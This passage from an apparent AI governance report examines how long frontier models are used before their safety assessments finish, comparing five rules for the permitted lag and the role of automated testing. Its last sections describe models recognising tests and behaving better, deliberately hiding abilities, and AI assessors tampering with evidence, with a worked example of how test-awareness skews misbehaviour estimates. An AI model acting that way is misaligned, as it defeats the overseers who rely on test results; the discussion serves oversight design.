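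The averages depend on which models are counted. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and 4.8, selected partners were already using a stronger model, Mythos Preview. Replacing those two with Mythos Preview raises Anthropic's average to 67 days, which makes little difference.

The choice matters more for Google. Between February and September 2026, it released no new Pro model but four models in its cheaper Flash line. Google described the first, Gemini 3.5 Flash, as its most intelligent model for sustained agentic and coding work. Counting that model would split the 223-day gap into gaps of 89 and 134 days. Google was also selling Gemini 4 Carbon by 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Adding Carbon alone would lower Google's average to at most 154 days.

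Assessors have to deal with smaller models too. From 18 November 2025 to 17 November 2026, Anthropic released at least 14 general-purpose language models on separate dates, or one every 26 days on average. Three of them, all smaller than Fable, came out within 16 days in September and October, according to DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), which tracks new models. OpenAI had ten release dates in the same year and Google at least nine, not counting their specialised models for coding, security, speech or images. Somebody has to decide whether each release needs more than a light check, though most may not.

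L/T only approximates the unassessed share because releases are unevenly spaced. The next table applies three hypothetical lags to the actual gaps between releases of leading models.

| Lag after each release | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 29% | 34% | 11% |
| 45 days | 59% | 69% | 24% |
| 90 days | 95% | 100% | 49% |

If each assessment took three months, then at the pace the companies released models, Google would have had a finished assessment of its newest model about half the time. Anthropic would always have released a newer model before the assessment was finished.

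All these figures measure the lag from release. Counting from the first internal use would lengthen it, by 42 days for Mythos Preview.

### Five ways to set the permitted lag

A hypothetical developer finishes training a new model every 45 days and wants to use each one immediately. Each assessment starts when training ends, takes 60 days, and can overlap with assessments of other models. If a rule permits a 30-day lag, the developer must wait for the first 30 days of the assessment and can use the model during the last 30.

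| Model | Training ends | Improvement | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 0 | Large | Online, for all customers |
| B | Day 45 | Small | Online, for all customers |
| C | Day 90 | Large | Internal, with close monitoring |
| D | Day 135 | Moderate | Published weights |

The five rules have these settings, which are invented:

- **Fixed days:** a lag of 30 days for every model.
- **Share of the interval:** a third of the release interval, which is 15 days here.
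- **Capability gain:** no lag after a large improvement, 30 days after a moderate one and 60 after a small one, always compared with the last fully assessed model.
- **Exposure and reversibility:** 60 days for monitored internal use, 30 for a model the company hosts for customers, and none for published weights.
- **Cap:** only one model at a time may be in use with an unfinished assessment.

| Rule | A waits | B waits | C waits | D waits | Total waiting | Total use before assessment ends |
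|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed days | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 120 | 120 |
| Share of the interval | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 180 | 60 |
| Capability gain | 60 | 15 | 60 | 30 | 165 | 75 |
| Exposure and reversibility | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Cap | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 195 |

The four assessments take 240 days of testing under any rule, and each rule splits those days between waiting and use. The totals depend on the invented settings, so which models wait is more interesting than the totals. Fixed days and the exposure rule give the same totals, but only the exposure rule keeps model D's weights from the public until all the results are in.

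#### Fixed days

Fixed deadlines already exist. The EU Code allows 15 business days for a late report, and Anthropic allows itself 30 days to analyse a significantly riskier internal model. Outsiders can check whether a company has met such a deadline if they can verify the event that starts it.

However, a fixed period allows the same lag for a minor update as for a major advance. It also takes up a larger share of the time between releases as they become more frequent. A lag of 21 days is 35% of a 60-day interval but 70% of a 30-day one.

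#### A share of the release interval

This rule would keep the unassessed share constant however often a company releases models. Nobody appears to have proposed it, and it has serious faults. The developer can't know the interval until it releases the next model, so the rule would have to use a forecast or a past average. It would also give the most time to the company with the slowest releases, even though a dangerous model is no safer when its successor comes later. A third of the average interval is about 62 days for Google and 20 for Anthropic.

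#### The gain in capability

Some rules have tied assessment to progress, such as Anthropic's former rule based on fourfold growth in effective compute. These rules set when an assessment is due but not how late it may be, so the sliding scale in the example is hypothetical. The EU Code could help with planning because it requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next risk tier.

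In the example, B is only slightly better than A, but A's assessment isn't finished when B is ready. B is compared with the last assessed model, so it counts as a large improvement until A's results come in on day 60. If B were compared with A instead, it could go into use on day 45 while the slightly weaker A was still waiting.

The difficulty is measuring the gain. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with Fable 5.1, released 69 days earlier:

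| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (AA-Briefcase, rubric score) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 4.6 |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 23.4 |
| Simulated robotics (RoboDojo) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 37.3 |

Whether Fable 5.2 was a small or a large improvement depends on the test. Some tests also can't measure further improvement because a model has already reached the top score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for its predecessor.

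A score can also change with how testers run the model. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 10.3% on one coding test and Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6%, but DemandSphere thought the difference more likely came from a change in the test software than from ability. Anthropic once required a sixfold safety buffer between its models and a capability threshold, but dropped the figure in 2024 because it considered the science too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

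#### Exposure and reversibility

The EU Code supports the principle behind this rule. Its examples of safeguards include limiting access to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and withholding a model's weights at first. It does not specify how many days these stages should last.

Some companies already work this way. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cybersecurity teams on 30 September 2026 and opened it to developers generally 13 days later. A version with looser limits on security work remained available only to users on an approved list, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The Chinese developer Z.ai offered its GLM-5.3 model first and published the weights in late August, after a safety review. Reflection AI, an American company, put users of its Beam model on a waiting list while it finished testing the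 safeguards, and promised to release the weights later (DemandSphere describes both cases).

The rule's weak point is its treatment of model C, which gets the full 60 days because few people use it. This ignores the risk of sabotage inside the company. A sensible version would also consider which systems the model can access, and would allow no lag for unsupervised work on sensitive ones.

Reversibility also depends on records. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. If an assessment uncovered a new form of misuse on day 60, the ordinary records from the first month would be gone. The company could stop further misuse but might not find the earlier cases. Developers should keep such records at least until the assessment is finished, with strict limits on who can read them.

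#### A cap on open assessments

A cap would delay the next model until the previous assessment is complete. Nobody appears to have proposed this exact rule for AI. The closest precedent is the commitment to pause that GovAI describes in Anthropic's original policy, but that pause depended on safeguards, not on whether an assessment was complete.

The cap gives developers a reason to finish assessments on time, even if no official notices a missed date. A company that gives its testing team too few resources delays its own next model. The cap also prevents an unlimited backlog. If a single team had to assess the four models one after another, B, C and D would wait 15, 30 and 45 days, and releases would slow to the team's pace.

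But the cap is weak on its own. In the example, the newest model is always unassessed, because each assessment ends on the day the next model goes into use. The cap also puts no pressure on a developer that has no successor ready. And if an outside assessor causes the delay, the developer still bears the consequences.

Combining the cap with the exposure rule works better. A and B wait 30 days each, C waits 15 and D waits 60, so the developer loses a total of 135 days. The cap affects only C, the powerful internal model that the exposure rule would have allowed into use at once. The combination still depends on judging correctly when an assessment is complete, so somebody other than the developer should be able to reject a hurried one.

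### Shortening the lag with automated testing

A faster assessment would make all these rules easier to meet. Computers already run many of the tests, and AI models help write tests, simulate users and read the results. Anthropic also plans to keep records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour and irregularities in training.

How much time faster tests save depends on which part of an assessment takes longest. Suppose 25 of the 60 days in the example go to tests a computer can run, followed by 35 days of laboratory work and outside review. Making the tests ten times faster shortens the assessment to 37.5 days. With a new model every 45 days, the average number of open assessments falls from 1.33 to 0.83, and each model's assessment is finished before the next model arrives. But if the laboratory study takes 60 days and runs alongside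 the tests, faster tests save nothing.

Automation helps most with frequent, small updates. A developer can rerun thousands of old tests overnight and compare the scores with the last assessed model's. Automated tools can also search far more conversations than people could read, as Anthropic's did when it looked for missed security incidents. People still have to decide whether the tests cover the right dangers.

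The more serious limit is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately hide an ability. The EU Code lists this among its examples of deception. Anthropic says it can't guarantee it will always be able to show that its systems won't commit sabotage, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Running more tests doesn't correct for this. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real tasks, recognises nine out of ten tests, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. In 100,000 automated tests, it will misbehave about ten times instead of 100, so the developer will estimate the rate at one in 10,000. A million such tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate.

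More realistic tests reduce the error. A developer can build them from real tasks, as OpenAI did with its replayed coding work, and compare the results with what monitors find in early internal use. If the model misbehaves much more often in real work than in tests, its other test results may be too favourable. Anthropic also plans to examine the model's internal workings and to check its auditing methods by trying to defeat them.

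Using AI as the assessor adds another risk, because the testing model may share the faults of the model it examines. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic anticipates that AI will do much of the research behind risk assessments and could tamper with the evidence. For the most capable systems, it wants analysts to consider carefully whether much of the key evidence has been manipulated. Those checks need people and time, so they would use up some of the days that automation saves.
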